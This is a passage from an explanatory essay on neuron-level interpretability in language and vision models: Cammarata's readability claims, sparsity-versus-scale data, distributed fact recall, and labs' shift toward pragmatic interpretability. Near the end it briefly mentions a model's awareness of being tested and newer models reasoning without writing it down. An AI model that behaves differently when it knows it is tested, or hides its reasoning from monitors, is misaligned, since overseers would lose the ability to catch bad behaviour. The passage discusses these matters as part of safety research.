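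The researchers conclude that the model remains dense in this basis but might be sparse in another. They also say that their measures do not scale well to frontier models. The study did not compare model sizes, so it cannot show whether interference grows with scale. It did find that individually readable features can have far too many connections for anyone to read.

### The dispute over neurons

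In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons had been readable all along. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started classed only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

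Cammarata thinks that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons extending their original job to related cases. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might think the neuron responded to unrelated things. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored.

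The essay extends the claim to models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). That paper reports tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is far smaller. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that networks are easy to interpret.

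Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on every pass through the model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron did. Using these descriptions, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. Simulating neurons from their descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating them.

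The first of these tests is easier than it sounds, because it compared passages that activated a neuron with random text. A description as rough as "American states" would often pick out a passage that activates a neuron for Colorado. The simulation test is more demanding because it checks whether the description predicts the activity that the rest of the model uses, including the strong activations where Tigges and colleagues found most of the neurons' influence.

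Cammarata's results in vision models bear more directly on size. The image classifier InceptionV1 seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

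If that pattern is general, neurons in larger networks could be easier to describe, but a broad function could be spread over more of them. Disabling car recognition would require ablating one neuron in the small network and perhaps dozens in the large one. However, the circuit for any one type of car would be more localized in the large network than in the small one.

In an earlier study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images activated it more. Across nine models, neither model size nor the amount of training data made units easier to understand, and no model did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). The two results may be compatible, because the nine models also differed in architecture, which Cammarata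 considers the main cause of unreadable neurons. But Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people could predict a unit's response, which is firmer evidence than a researcher's own judgment that the unit is readable.

### Smaller shares, larger numbers

Like the counts of attention heads, the sparsity result from Tigges and colleagues raises the question of whether to measure a number or a share. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied a similar test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group found how many of the most active neurons it had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

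| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons needed rose in every model family, while their share of all neurons fell. In Gemma 3, the total number of neurons grew 36-fold and the number needed grew 20.5-fold, so the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. If the number needed is proportional to *N*^α, where *N* is now the total number of neurons, α is log 20.5 / log 36, or about 0.84. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had reported a similar tendency in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The larger models represented features more sparsely on average, although individual features followed several different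 patterns.

These counts cover everything a model does to predict a token, so they don't measure the size of any one circuit. A larger model does more, such as drawing on facts that a smaller one never learned. The limit of 2.9% is also stricter in absolute terms for a larger model, because its loss is lower. A single behaviour could therefore use the same number of neurons at every model size while the total rose as it does in the table.

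The test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also left out some active neurons, because Tigges and colleagues did not ablate the "shared expert", a block that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included its neurons in the count, the proportion of active neurons kept rose from about 8% to 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the proportion to 12% for the same rise in loss. Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping similar tokens made neurons look almost as selective as they did within the router's groups. inneratom-ai has not repeated that check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

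### Readable parts and distributed facts

A neuron can have a clear meaning without being necessary for anything. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found this in the recall of facts, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They interpreted neurons by what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as by what makes it fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Yet they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

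One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" both when the context is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what makes it fire, but its contribution is the same in both contexts. It is easy to interpret and has more than one use, so ablating it could weaken the model's recall of two unrelated facts.

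Having to change many neurons does not by itself show degeneracy, since their contributions might add up. Shone and Dunlap describe facts as travelling along several interpretable paths, which makes it plausible that some paths can substitute for others. Confirming this would still require ablating the paths jointly. Interpretable neurons would make that much easier than a blind search, because researchers could choose which groups to ablate based on what the neurons add to the output.

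A function can also be localized in units that are not very readable. In the models that Qin and colleagues tested, removing a handful of units caused a general collapse, which showed that the units were essential but not what they did. Distributed functions are not always made up of readable neurons either. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, single neurons gave poorer explanations than principal components, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. How widely a function is spread also varies within large language models. On a true-or-false task, one or two neurons accounted for a large part of the verdict in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

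Readable neurons have practical uses even when functions are spread over many of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer open models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Most of the "unlearning" methods tested in the study appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Ablation results could mislead in the same way, since a model may stop giving an answer while the knowledge behind it remains.

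### Frontier systems and the laboratories' priorities

Outside researchers cannot ablate parts of a model whose weights are private, so most published ablation studies use open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's methods would work on their undisclosed architectures, but expects at least some to carry over. The laboratories can intervene on their own models, but Anthropic's published interventions mostly suppress or strengthen chosen directions and features, as in the experiment on harmful questions, and do not remove every head or neuron in turn. Such experiments can show that a direction influences a behaviour, but not how many other parts could produce it.

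Both Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced DeepMind's change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose those where it had a comparative advantage, and measure its progress by experiment. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited an influential example, Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested.

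Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now focuses more on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's first reason is that developers need interpretability now, to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it in training and use. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitoring internal activity directly is more urgent. The team also investigates incidents in which models have behaved badly.

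These reasons concern what safety work needs and how soon. They would apply equally if every behaviour had a small circuit with no backups, so the change of priorities is not evidence that large models compute in a more distributed way. Olah and colleagues had earlier identified interference weights as a technical obstacle to reverse-engineering whole models, and thought it might be the fundamental one. Interference weights would clutter a map of the network even if none of its parts could replace another.
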